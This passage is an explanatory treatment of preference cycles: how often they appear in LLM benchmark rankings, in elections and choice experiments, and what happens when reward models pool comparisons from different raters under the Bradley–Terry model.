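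In the Formal Logic rankings, every model comes last on some metric (GPT-3.5 on accuracy, GPT-4 on time and Qwen1.5 on length), so none of them can be the middle option and the rankings fail the condition.

Gordienko and colleagues checked how often the condition holds on HELM MMLU with three metrics. The percentages cover all 83 sets of models and all 57 subjects.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | No cycle |
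|---|---|---|
| Three versions of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two versions of accuracy, and time or length | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One version of accuracy, time and length | 39.8% | 80.8% |

The condition therefore holds almost always when the metrics measure nearly the same thing and conflict little, and least often when they measure different things and a guarantee would be most useful. It also holds less often as models are added. Across all sets of three metrics, the rankings were single-peaked in 92.6% of cases with three models, but in only 22.6% with nine. Random rankings would be single-peaked 77.8% of the time with three models and almost never with nine, so the metrics do share some structure.

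Many sets of rankings that aren't single-peaked produce no cycle, as the last row of the table shows. The difference was even larger on OpenML, a collection of 80 datasets on which Gordienko and colleagues compared seven simpler programs by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The rankings were single-peaked on none of the datasets, but counting gave a complete ranking on 40 of them. On another 21, one program beat all the others and the cycle was among the programs below it, so someone who only needs to choose the best program can ignore it.

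If no option beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend shortlisting the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. The user then picks from the shortlist according to their own priorities. On Formal Logic, all three models make the shortlist. A user who cares most about accuracy would pick GPT-4, and one who cares most about speed would pick Qwen1.5.

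## Majority cycles among consistent voters

A majority cycle can arise even when each voter is perfectly consistent, because the conflicting rankings belong to different people rather than to one person counting attributes. Condorcet's example needs only three voters, who rank the options like the three friends choosing a restaurant: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

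In a large population where a third of the people hold each ranking, every majority is still two thirds. But how often a learner finds a cycle depends on how it distributes its questions among them.

### One population, asked in different ways

If one voter judges all three pairs, the answers follow that voter's ranking and never form a cycle. Suppose instead that the learner asks a fresh, randomly chosen voter about each pair. Each answer agrees with the majority with probability 2/3, and the answers form a cycle if all three agree with it or all three disagree:

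(2/3)³ + (1/3)³ = 8/27 + 1/27 = 33.3%.

This is more than the 25% that errors can produce under strong stochastic transitivity, even though nobody made a mistake. The record combines one person's opinion of A and B with two other people's opinions of the remaining pairs, so the combined preferences need not be transitive.

If a learner asks several voters about each pair and keeps the majority answer, cycles become more common here, although the same method reduces them for the tired teacher. The majority of five random voters matches the population's majority on a given pair with probability 0.79, so the cycle rate is 0.79³ + 0.21³, or about 50%.

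| Voters asked about each pair | Fresh voters for each pair | Same voters for all three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 42.4% | 22.2% |
| 5 | 50.3% | 37.0% |
| 11 | 67.8% | 63.4% |
| 25 | 88.1% | 87.5% |

Both columns approach 100% as the number of voters grows. Using the same voters for all three pairs therefore prevents cycles only if the learner also keeps each voter's answers separate instead of taking majorities. Only people with the ranking B, C, A prefer B to A, so a group prefers A to B unless more than half of its members hold that ranking. The other two pairs work the same way. The group's majorities therefore form a cycle unless more than half of its members share one of the three rankings, which becomes less likely in larger groups.

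The three rankings needn't be equally common either. If 45% of people rank the options A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, A, B, then 65% prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A.

The share of circular triples can be noticeably above 25% only in small sets of options. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya describe a large set split into three groups that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, while options within a group are evenly matched. A random triple has a 2/9 chance of including one option from each group, and such triples are always circular. It has a 1/9 chance of coming from a single group, and a quarter of those triples are circular. The remaining triples are never circular. The overall share is therefore 2/9 + 1/36, or exactly 25%, the same as for a judge who guesses on every pair.

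### When every ranking is equally likely

Condorcet's population was chosen to produce a cycle. To estimate how often cycles would arise otherwise, voting theorists often assume that each voter draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. They call this assumption impartial culture.

Suppose three voters each rank three options at random. The first voter may have any ranking. To complete a cycle, the second must have one of two rankings out of the six possible, and the third must have the one that remains. The probability of a majority cycle is therefore 2/6 × 1/6, or 5.6%.

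For a very large electorate it is about 8.8%. To see why, put three questions to each voter: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? Record each yes as +1 and each no as −1. The majorities form a cycle if all three totals have the same sign. A voter with a ranking can never give the same answer to all three questions, so the three answers always add up to +1 or −1, and the square of their sum is always 1. If ρ is the correlation between any two answers, the average of that square is 3 + 6ρ, so ρ must be −1/3. In a large electorate the totals follow a normal distribution with the same correlation, and the probability that all three have the same sign is

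1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) = 8.8%.

If the answers were uncorrelated, the probability of a cycle would be 25%. The consistency of individual voters therefore removes almost two thirds of the cycles that guessing would produce. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) extends the calculation to any number of candidates and shows that the large-electorate value is very accurate even for small odd numbers of voters. With 101 voters, for example, the exact probability of a cycle is 8.7%.

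With more than three options, a set can have a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, and still contain a cycle among the options below it. We therefore have to distinguish having a cycle somewhere in the set from having no Condorcet winner.

Smith (2009), in *The Romanian 2009 presidential election featured one or more high Condorcet cycles*, reports that under impartial culture, large electorates have no Condorcet winner 8.8% of the time with three options, 17.5% with four, and about 51% with ten. The probability approaches 100% as the number of options grows.

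A small group choosing among many options is also unlikely to have a Condorcet winner. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, worked out how fast the probability falls as the number of options grows, for any fixed odd number of voters. With three voters, the probability is proportional to one over the square root of the number of options, so quadrupling the options halves it. With five voters, multiplying the options by eight cuts it to a quarter.

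Sauermann shows that a Condorcet winner can be much less likely in other populations than under impartial culture, which some theorists had thought was the worst case. In Condorcet's own example, the chance of a cycle approaches 100% as more people vote, whereas under impartial culture it approaches 8.8%.

We can also assume that every combination of shares for the six rankings is equally likely. In a simulation, Liu and colleagues found that about 6% of the combinations lead to a cycle, and Smith gives the exact value as 1/16, or 6.25%.

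### Many options and few raters

Liu and colleagues prove a much stronger result about cycles in their paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*. They use the Luce model, in which each option has a positive weight and each voter builds a ranking from the top. The voter picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining options in the same way. If the weights are equal, the model is impartial culture.

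Suppose that at least three voters rank n options, and that all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits. Then

P(at least one majority cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding every cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as options are added.

We can see why by dividing the options into separate groups of three. In the Luce model, how voters rank the options in one group is independent of how they rank those in another, so each group has an independent chance of a cycle. With three voters and equal weights, that chance is 1/18, or about 5.6%. Thirty options make ten groups, and the probability that at least one has a cycle is 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. Three hundred options make a hundred groups, and the probability is 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher, because cycles can also involve options from different groups.

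Unequal weights make cycles rarer but don't prevent them. If three options have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three voters produce a majority cycle 2.5% of the time, less than half the rate for equal weights. With enough such groups, a cycle somewhere is still almost certain.

These cycles, however, have a different origin from Condorcet's. In the Luce model, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a voter ranks A above B is A's share of the combined weight of A and B. If the weights differ, most people in the population therefore prefer the option with the larger weight in every pair, so the population has no majority cycles. Cycles appear only in small panels, whose majorities sometimes differ from the population's by chance. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, fewer than one in a thousand panels of 101 voters would produce a cycle.

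Asking more people therefore removes a cycle among options with different Luce weights but makes Condorcet's cycle more certain. This is consistent with the theorem, which fixes the number of voters while the number of options grows. When the weights are unequal, Liu and colleagues allow the constants to depend on the number of voters, so a larger panel may need many more options before a cycle becomes likely. The cycles that remain in a large panel will mostly involve options with nearly equal weights, because the population is almost evenly split between them.

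The Luce model also leaves out much of the structure of real groups. All voters draw their rankings independently from the same weights, so there are no blocs with opposing tastes. Every possible ranking has some chance of occurring, which excludes populations whose rankings are all single-peaked, where an odd number of voters never produces a majority cycle.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will almost certainly fail to capture the raters' majority preferences when there are many possible answers. One cycle is enough for this conclusion. A hundred answers contain 161,700 triples, and the theorem shows only that at least one of them is likely to be cyclic, not how many are.

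### Majority cycles in elections

Researchers rarely have the data to detect a majority cycle in an election, because most ballots record only a first choice. They need ranked ballots or a survey of voters' views on every candidate.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, used surveys conducted after 253 national elections in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. More than 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They converted each person's ratings into a ranking, with ties for equal ratings, and compared every pair of parties or candidates by majority. A ranking based on scores cannot be cyclic, so any cycle had to come from combining different people's rankings.

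All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru in 2011, and even there the evidence for a cycle was weak. When Barbaro and Kurella repeatedly drew random samples from the Peruvian respondents, 73.9% of the samples gave a ranking rather than a cycle. When they also weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo beat all the other candidates in 96.7% of samples.

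They also checked every set of three parties or candidates, including those with no chance of winning. Only 5 of the 8,099 triples (0.06%) were cyclic. The impartial culture model would predict about 710.

*BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and all but two had a Condorcet winner. One cycle occurred in a 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick, Resnick to Manigo, and Manigo to Hutchinson. Manigo's margin over Hutchinson was only 48 votes out of more than 22,000.

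The same paper identifies a 2021 Minneapolis city council election as the only earlier example among the hundreds of elections that researchers had checked. Voters there could not rank all five candidates, and complete rankings might have removed the cycle. An incomplete ballot gives no order among the candidates it leaves out, so different groups of voters decide different pairs. This is a milder form of asking new voters about each pair.

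Other reported cycles come from polls. In *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001) found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. Nobody had previously documented a majority cycle in a large electorate. In *Trump, Condorcet and Borda*, Kurrild-Klitgaard (2018) identified a possible cycle among Jeb Bush, Ted Cruz and Scott Walker in early polling of Republican voters for the 2016 presidential primaries.

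Smith's Romanian example shows how uncertain such evidence can be. In Romania's 2009 presidential runoff, Traian Basescu beat Mircea Geoana by less than one percentage point. Smith inferred from earlier polls that voters preferred Geoana to a third candidate, Sorin Oprescu, and Oprescu to Basescu. He was 99.7% confident that this cycle existed.

However, only two conventional polls had compared Geoana with Oprescu. In one of them, Geoana was also ahead of Basescu, and Basescu was ahead of Oprescu, so that poll ranked the three candidates without a cycle. In the other, Geoana and Basescu were tied. The full cycle appears only when Smith combines polls of different people with the official result. Most of the late polls had overstated Geoana's support against Basescu, and they may have overstated it against Oprescu too. Smith acknowledges that the pollsters' errors cast some doubt on his conclusions.

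Cycles may be more common in parliaments. Kurrild-Klitgaard lists several cases from the US Congress, including two that the political scientist William Riker reconstructed from votes on amendments in 1911 and 1956. But these cases depend on inferences about what the members preferred. Legislators can also create a cycle on purpose by proposing an amendment that a majority likes but that turns another majority against the whole bill.

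In 2014 the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen combined 37 earlier studies, which reported 25 cycles in 265 elections. That is 9.4%, close to the 8.8% expected for three options under impartial culture, but the agreement is probably a coincidence. The elections differed in their numbers of voters and options, and researchers are more likely to write about elections with cycles than about those without.

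### Why real cycles are rarer

Impartial culture assumes that the population is evenly split on every pair. Majorities then arise purely by chance, and the probability of a cycle stays near 8.8% even with a million voters. Real populations are almost never split so evenly. With a million voters, chance typically moves the result for a pair by only 0.05 percentage points, so if 50.2% of the population prefers A to B, a majority of the voters almost certainly will too. A cycle among the voters then requires a cycle in the population's own majority preferences, as in Condorcet's example.

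Majority cycles are rare in real electorates because voters tend to judge parties by the same few political differences. If three parties lie on a line from left to right, few people rank the middle one last. If all rankings were single-peaked, nobody would, but Barbaro and Kurella point out that real electorates contain almost every possible ranking. Cycles are still rare because some rankings are much less common than others.

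They illustrate this with the 2017 Dutch election, where three parties were almost tied: from left to right, GroenLinks, D66 and the VVD. Among 938 respondents, 342 preferred D66 to the VVD and 327 preferred the VVD to D66. The VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly led GroenLinks, so D66 was the Condorcet winner.

Reversing the two closest of these results would create a cycle: GroenLinks over the VVD, the VVD over D66, and D66 over GroenLinks. A slightly different sample would not easily reverse both, because most people who prefer the VVD to D66 are on the right and also prefer the VVD to GroenLinks. Adding more of them to the sample could reverse the VVD's loss to D66, but it would also widen the VVD's lead over GroenLinks. The VVD would then be the Condorcet winner instead of D66, and there would still be no cycle. Only people who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and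 D66 last would help to reverse both results, and just 50 of the 938 respondents chose that ranking. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that several narrow majorities don't by themselves make a cycle likely.

To test the explanation more generally, they predicted people's ratings of parties from the ideological distance between person and party. Distance alone explained about half of the variation in ratings, and 83% when combined with differences between respondents and between elections. A single left–right line was often too simple, since describing the ratings took two dimensions in 34% of elections and three in another 49%. A Condorcet winner is not guaranteed when there is more than one dimension. The data still contain almost no cycles, so voters' preferences can be considerably more complicated than a single line without producing them.

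Cycles are more likely in small groups, because chance can still decide the majorities. *BallotRank* also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service that people use for all kinds of group decisions. Of these polls, 26.4% had no Condorcet winner, although some of those may have had ties instead of cycles. Polls with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots and nine options on average. Under impartial culture, 25 voters choosing among ten options would have no Condorcet winner 47.5% of the time, so even these small groups seem to agree more than random voters would.

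Cycles are much less common in larger groups. In an earlier count, Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found cycles in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. We would expect this if most cycles in small polls were accidents of who voted. If Condorcet's kind of disagreement were common, cycles would persist in the larger polls. The number of options matters too. Smith reports estimates from a statistical model fitted to real elections, in which the chance of no Condorcet winner rises from 1.2% with three candidates to 25% with thirty.

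What is being ranked also matters. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) treats many kinds of rankings as votes, including the results of Formula 1 races and stages of the Tour de France. In 86% of these collections, one option beat all the others, and in another 8% an option was never beaten but tied with at least one other. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other. For rankings of cities, the corresponding figures were 37%, 28% and 35%. Cities can be attractive in many unrelated ways, so rankings of them may lack the shared structure found in rankings of political parties.

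### Averages that describe nobody

Researchers can also create majority cycles by accident when they pool the choices of different participants in an experiment. Suppose 300 people choose between A, B and C in pairs, and 100 of them have each of Condorcet's three rankings. For every pair, 200 people choose one way and 100 the other. If people were evenly split, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. A researcher who looked only at these totals would confidently reject transitivity, although all 300 participants satisfy it. A larger sample with the same proportions would make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

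Davis-Stober, Park and colleagues (2016) raised this problem in *Reported violations of rationality may be aggregation artifacts*, a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* responding to an experiment by Konstantinos Tsetsos and others. Tsetsos's group had reported that how much people valued an option depended on the options it competed with. Davis-Stober and colleagues argued that averaging over people who differ can make a group appear irrational even when its members are not. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) rejected this explanation for their results.

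That dispute concerns one experiment, but the problem is general. *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences* extends it beyond transitivity: when people all follow one theory of choice, their pooled answers can look as if they followed a competing theory. As *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* explains, researchers often pool answers because they have too few from each participant to analyse separately. They then implicitly assume that the participants don't differ.

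Averages can also hide cycles. If half of the participants prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half have the opposite preferences, the group splits evenly on each pair. The totals then look as if nobody has any preference, although everyone's preferences are cyclic. Birnbaum and Gutierrez found a less extreme case in their experiments with Tversky's gambles, where the majority choices did not reveal the few participants who seemed to have cyclic preferences.

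To avoid both mistakes, researchers can ask each participant about all three pairs and check each person's answers for cycles before combining them. Loomes and colleagues did this in their experiment with gambles, so the 46 cycles they reported could not have come from differences between participants.

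## One person whose ranking changes from day to day

One person can hold all three of Condorcet's rankings at different times. Regenwetter and colleagues tell the story of a doctoral student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week. Each time he offers her two of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). After offering each pair 30 times, he finds that she chose A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times, and he starts to doubt her rationality.

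She explains that she teaches in a different building each day and picks whichever place is closer. Suppose Jim offered her each pair of places ten times on each day.

| Day | Places from nearest to farthest | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A, 10 times | B, 10 times | A, 10 times |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B, 10 times | B, 10 times | C, 10 times |
| Friday | C, A, B | A, 10 times | C, 10 times | C, 10 times |
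| All days | | A, 20 of 30 | B, 20 of 30 | C, 20 of 30 |

Each day's choices follow a ranking by distance, and such a ranking can't contain a cycle. The cycle appears only in the bottom row, which adds up the choices from all three days, as an election adds up the votes of Condorcet's voters.

### What a mixture of rankings can produce

A mixture model describes the adviser's choices. In this model, each choice follows one of several complete rankings, drawn with fixed probabilities. P(A over B) is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. Monday's and Friday's rankings do so, and each has probability 1/3, so P(A over B) = 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

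The model allows any rankings with any probabilities, but it still can't produce every set of choice probabilities. Take a single ranking. Count 1 if it places A above B, add 1 if it places B above C, and subtract 1 if it places A above C. The ranking A, B, C gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and C, B, A gives 0. A total of 2 would require A above B and B above C without A above C, which is impossible in a ranking. Every ranking therefore gives at most 1, and so does the average over any mixture:

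P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. It must hold for any three options labelled A, B and C, in any order, which gives 20 separate inequalities for five options. If choice probabilities for up to five options satisfy all of them, some mixture of rankings can produce those probabilities, but larger sets need further conditions.

For Jim's adviser the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so her cycle is as strong as a mixture of rankings allows. If she had chosen each place over the next 70% of the time, the sum would have been 1.1, and no schedule of daily rankings could have explained her choices.

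### An adviser who looks more consistent

Jim considers switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. This adviser chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. These figures satisfy weak stochastic transitivity because all three are above 50%. But they violate the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 is 1.1, which is above the limit of 1.

If she also picked the nearest place, she would have to be closer to B than to A on 10% of occasions, and closer to C than to B on at most another 10%. On the remaining 80% or more, A would be closer than B and B closer than C, so she should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that only Bob's adviser gives any reason to question her rationality.

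However, their model does not allow for mistakes. If Bob's adviser always ranked the places A, B, C but chose wrongly 10% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 30% of the time on A and C, her choices would produce the same figures. It would be odd for her to make the most mistakes on the pair furthest apart in her ranking, but her preferences would be transitive.

Weak stochastic transitivity tests whether a person's varying choices could come from one fixed ranking, with mistakes less than half the time on each pair, while the triangle inequality tests whether they could come from changing rankings without any mistakes.

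| Person | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | violated | satisfied |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | satisfied | violated |
| The kettle buyer | 100% | 100% | 0% | violated | violated |
| Someone who tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | satisfied | satisfied |

The last row is a warning about both tests, since a person can pass them without having any preferences at all.

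The triangle inequality is harder to meet by accident than weak stochastic transitivity. According to a companion paper by the same researchers, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), the triangle inequality allows two thirds of the possible combinations of probabilities for three options, while weak stochastic transitivity allows three quarters. For five options, the shares are 5% and about 12%.

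### Tversky's students and 18 others

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the new test to the eight students whom Tversky had selected for his gambles. Six of them violated at least one triangle inequality, but only student 3 did so by more than chance could easily explain. Student 1 violated six of the 20 inequalities, each by a small amount, and chance would produce a result like that about a third of the time.

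Student 6 is a borderline case. For gambles A, C and E the sum is 0.90 + 0.65 − 0.20 = 1.35, far above the limit, yet the test gives a probability of about 5% for such a result. At least two results at or below 5% would occur by chance in about 6% of groups of eight. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that we should also count the ten volunteers whom Tversky screened out, assuming they would have passed the test. Two such results would then be unremarkable, because at least two would occur by chance in about 23% of groups of 18.

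They also reanalyzed 107 sets of data that pooled the choices of different participants, including some from the experiments with gambles described earlier. Twelve lay outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, about as many as chance would produce. These pooled results show only that a population of people with rankings could have made the choices. But when T. A. Waite tested grey jays separately, four of the 12 birds violated the model significantly.

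For their experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 students without preselecting them. The students saw three sets of five gambles and chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair within a set. The first set used Tversky's prizes, adjusted for inflation. In the second, all the gambles had the same average payout, which made the choices harder. The third offered prizes such as 40 film rentals or 15 sandwiches. Decoys came between these choices, and each student played one of their chosen gambles for real.

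Seventeen of the 18 students fitted the mixture model on all three sets. The other violated it significantly on both sets with cash prizes. Of the 54 combinations of student and set, 36 satisfied every inequality, so no significance test was needed. (The paper's text gives this number as 23, but its table lists 36.)

The number of cycles was a poor guide to which students fitted the model. Grouping a student's choices into rounds of ten pairs gives 200 triples in 20 rounds. The student who violated the model had 29 circular triples on one set and 46 on the other. Another student satisfied every inequality but had 49, almost exactly the 50 we would expect from someone tossing a coin. A good fit may therefore mean only that the person found the gambles hard to tell apart.

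Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, applied the test to 13 patients with damage to a part of the brain involved in judging value. The patients chose among artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and produced cycles in 9.9% of triples, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. But their choices were consistent with the mixture model in all 39 tests, while choices in the comparison groups were inconsistent with it in six of 90. The researchers conclude that the damage makes preferences less stable but not intransitive.

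### Two people with the same percentages

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agrees that weak stochastic transitivity can mislead, but objects that the triangle inequality can too. Both conditions depend only on the percentage for each pair, not on which answers a person gave together. He compares two imaginary people who judge all three pairs in each of 100 rounds.

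| Answers in one round | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking B, C, A | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking C, A, B | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Total for A over B** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total for B over C** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total for C over A** | 67 | 66 |

The first person has a ranking in every round and the second never does, yet their totals are almost the same and both satisfy the triangle inequality. The second person satisfies it because cycles in opposite directions offset each other. In the inequality's sum, a round with the first cycle counts as 2 and a round with the opposite cycle counts as −1, so the average is 0.66 × 2 − 0.34 = 0.98. Rankings that count as 0, such as A, C, B, can also lower the average enough to hide cycles. Satisfying the inequality is therefore not evidence that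 a person has a ranking at any moment, although a clear violation is evidence against a mixture of rankings.

Birnbaum's second objection is that the significance test assumes independent answers, as if the person drew a new ranking for each one. But all the answers Jim's adviser gives on a Monday follow that day's ranking. Birnbaum checked whether the 18 students in the experiment were more like her. For 15 of them, answers tended to be more alike in rounds that were close together than in rounds that were far apart. If their answers had been independent, 15 or more would show this tendency only about 0.4% of the time. In other experiments, he and Jeffrey Bahra found people who reversed all 20 of their choices between one block of questions and another.

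The assumption is even less plausible in pooled data, because people have different preferences. Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked 327 students to choose twice between the first two of Tversky's gambles, and 22% changed their answer. About 45% would have changed it if each answer had been a new random draw from the whole group's preferences.

Looking at answers together can also reveal possible cycles that the test misses. One of the 17 students who fitted the model showed the pattern Tversky predicted, usually taking the bigger prize on three neighbouring pairs of gambles but taking the better chance 80% of the time when the gambles were three steps apart. The student made all four choices in 12 of 20 rounds. A mixture that draws a new ranking for every choice would produce them together in at most 32% of rounds, or about six. Birnbaum cautions that this was the most striking of several possible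 sets of four gambles, so the result may still be chance.

### How Regenwetter's side replied

Regenwetter and colleagues use the percentages for each pair mainly because estimating how common each whole pattern of answers is would require far more data. Five gambles make ten pairs, so there are ten choice probabilities to estimate but 1,024 possible patterns, far too many for 20 rounds. The researchers acknowledge that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also fit their results, but they prefer the simpler model until a better one is found.

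*Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013), which Regenwetter co-wrote, separates the triangle inequality from the significance test. Only the test's margin of error depends on the answers being independent. The inequality doesn't require independence, because each ranking contributes at most 1 to the sum, whether the person changes rankings at every question or once a month.

They then tested independence by counting how often each student's answer to a pair changed from one presentation to the next. Only 17 of 540 tests, or 3%, were significant, no more than chance would produce. They also report that Birnbaum's evidence came from only one of the three sets of gambles and was not found for the same students in the other two. But each of their tests used just 20 answers to a single pair, so it could miss a slight drift that affected all of a student's choices. Birnbaum had combined the pairs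 to look for such a drift.

The two sides disagree more about what else makes choices vary than about cycles. Birnbaum also considers the evidence for Tversky's kind of cycle weak, and thinks most of the 18 students had one ranking and made mistakes. In his alternative, the true-and-error model, preferences can change between blocks of questions, and people make random errors within each block.

### Recording the day

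Jim could have resolved the puzzle by writing down the day of each meeting. Without the day, Bradley–Terry scores predict the adviser's choices no better than a coin toss, while a learner that estimates each pair separately can predict two thirds of them correctly. Given the day as well, that learner can predict every choice correctly.

It can still use scores to do this, but it needs a separate score for each place on each day or, better, each place's distance from the adviser's classroom. With distances, it can also predict what she will choose when she teaches in a new building or when Jim suggests a fourth place. The kettle buyer is different because their three choices form a cycle even on a single afternoon.

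The learner also has to ask about each pair under the same mix of circumstances. Suppose Jim had offered the choice between A and B only on Mondays, B and C only on Wednesdays, and A and C only on Fridays. The adviser would have chosen A over B, B over C and C over A every time. The sum in the triangle inequality would be 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and her record would look like the kettle buyer's, although she chose by distance throughout. Asking the questions in random order makes this accident unlikely.

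Often nobody can observe the circumstance that changes a person's ranking. Birnbaum describes a person who pays less and less attention to differences in the chance of winning during an experiment. At first they rank five gambles from most to least likely to win, and by the end their ranking is reversed. A learner can't observe this change of attitude, but it can record when the person made each choice and give more weight to recent ones.

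Even a rough record of when each answer was given can help a learner predict choices. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) gives an example in which a person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks. They choose A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other twelve. A learner given only the totals, 40% A and 60% B, would predict that the two answers in a block differ 48% of the time if it treated them as independent. In fact the two answers always match, so a learner that also records the block can predict the second answer perfectly from the first.

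Recording circumstances can also explain away any cycle, because if every choice has its own circumstance, no two choices ever have to agree. To test whether the day explains the adviser's choices, Jim would have to offer her all three pairs on the same Monday. If she still chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the cycle would not be due to her timetable.

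## Pooled raters in the training of language models

Developers who train a reward model usually don't record who made each comparison. They store the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer as one row of a table, which combines rows from many raters. Most pairs get only one judgment, because a second would double the cost.

Training then looks for scores r that make the sum of the following quantity over all rows as small as possible:

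log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, since each term is minus the logarithm of the model's probability for the rater's choice. If two raters disagree about a pair, one's row increases the difference between the two scores and the other's reduces it. Suppose 65 of 100 raters prefer A to B. Fitted to this pair alone, A's score is higher than B's by log(0.65/0.35), or 0.62. The fit would be the same if one hesitant rater had judged the pair 100 times and picked A 65 times, so the scores can't be used to distinguish a divided group from an unsure person.

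### What one reward model makes of three groups

Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. If a developer samples all three pairs equally often and fits one score per answer, the scores are about 0.13 for B, 0.07 for A and −0.20 for C.

| Pair | Share of raters | Fitted model |
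|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fitted ranking is B, A, C. It agrees with only one of the three majorities, and not a single rater holds it.

B comes first because of its total. Raising A's score improves the fit as long as A has won more comparisons than the model predicts, and worsens it after that. At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins therefore add up to its actual wins. These totals are

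- A: 0.65 + 0.40 = 1.05
- B: 0.35 + 0.75 = 1.10
- C: 0.25 + 0.60 = 0.85.

An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted total, because the model gives it a higher probability of beating every other answer. So the scores rank the answers in the same order as the totals. Dividing each total by two, the number of opponents, gives the Borda score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks by Borda score for any number of answers and any mixture of raters. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

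Putting B first isn't obviously a mistake, because a majority would prefer another answer whichever one came first: 60% prefer C to A, 65% prefer A to B, and 75% prefer B to C. Borda scoring is a reasonable way to settle such a conflict, but the developer is using it without having chosen it.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. If raters judge A against B twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted ranking becomes A, B, C, even though no rater has changed their mind. A also overtakes B if the developer adds a near-copy of B and raters are evenly split between the two. The totals are then 1.70 for A, 1.60 each for B and its copy, and 1.10 for C. Developers usually have a language model write the answers, so which idea gets the highest reward can depend on how often the model rephrases each one.

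If the three groups are equally large, the majorities are the same as in the example of the three friends, and the reward model gives the responses equal scores even though no rater considers them equally good.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the rater was following and any random error in their judgment.

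"Distributional Preference Learning" illustrates a problem with pooling raters through the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons leads it to leave the grants out.

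As an invented example, suppose the information makes each of the 80% of users with high incomes worse off by 1 unit and each of the other 20% better off by 10. The average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2, but the answer with the information wins only 20% of comparisons. If the gain were 2 instead of 10, the average effect would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. No method can therefore recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general. They add that averaging benefits is also risky, because it gives the most weight to people with extreme preferences.

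Hidden context is harmless if it adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, because the fitted order then matches the order of average benefit. This condition holds for the tired teacher, whose mistakes don't depend on what an essay says, but not for the students, whose income affects how they value one kind of answer.

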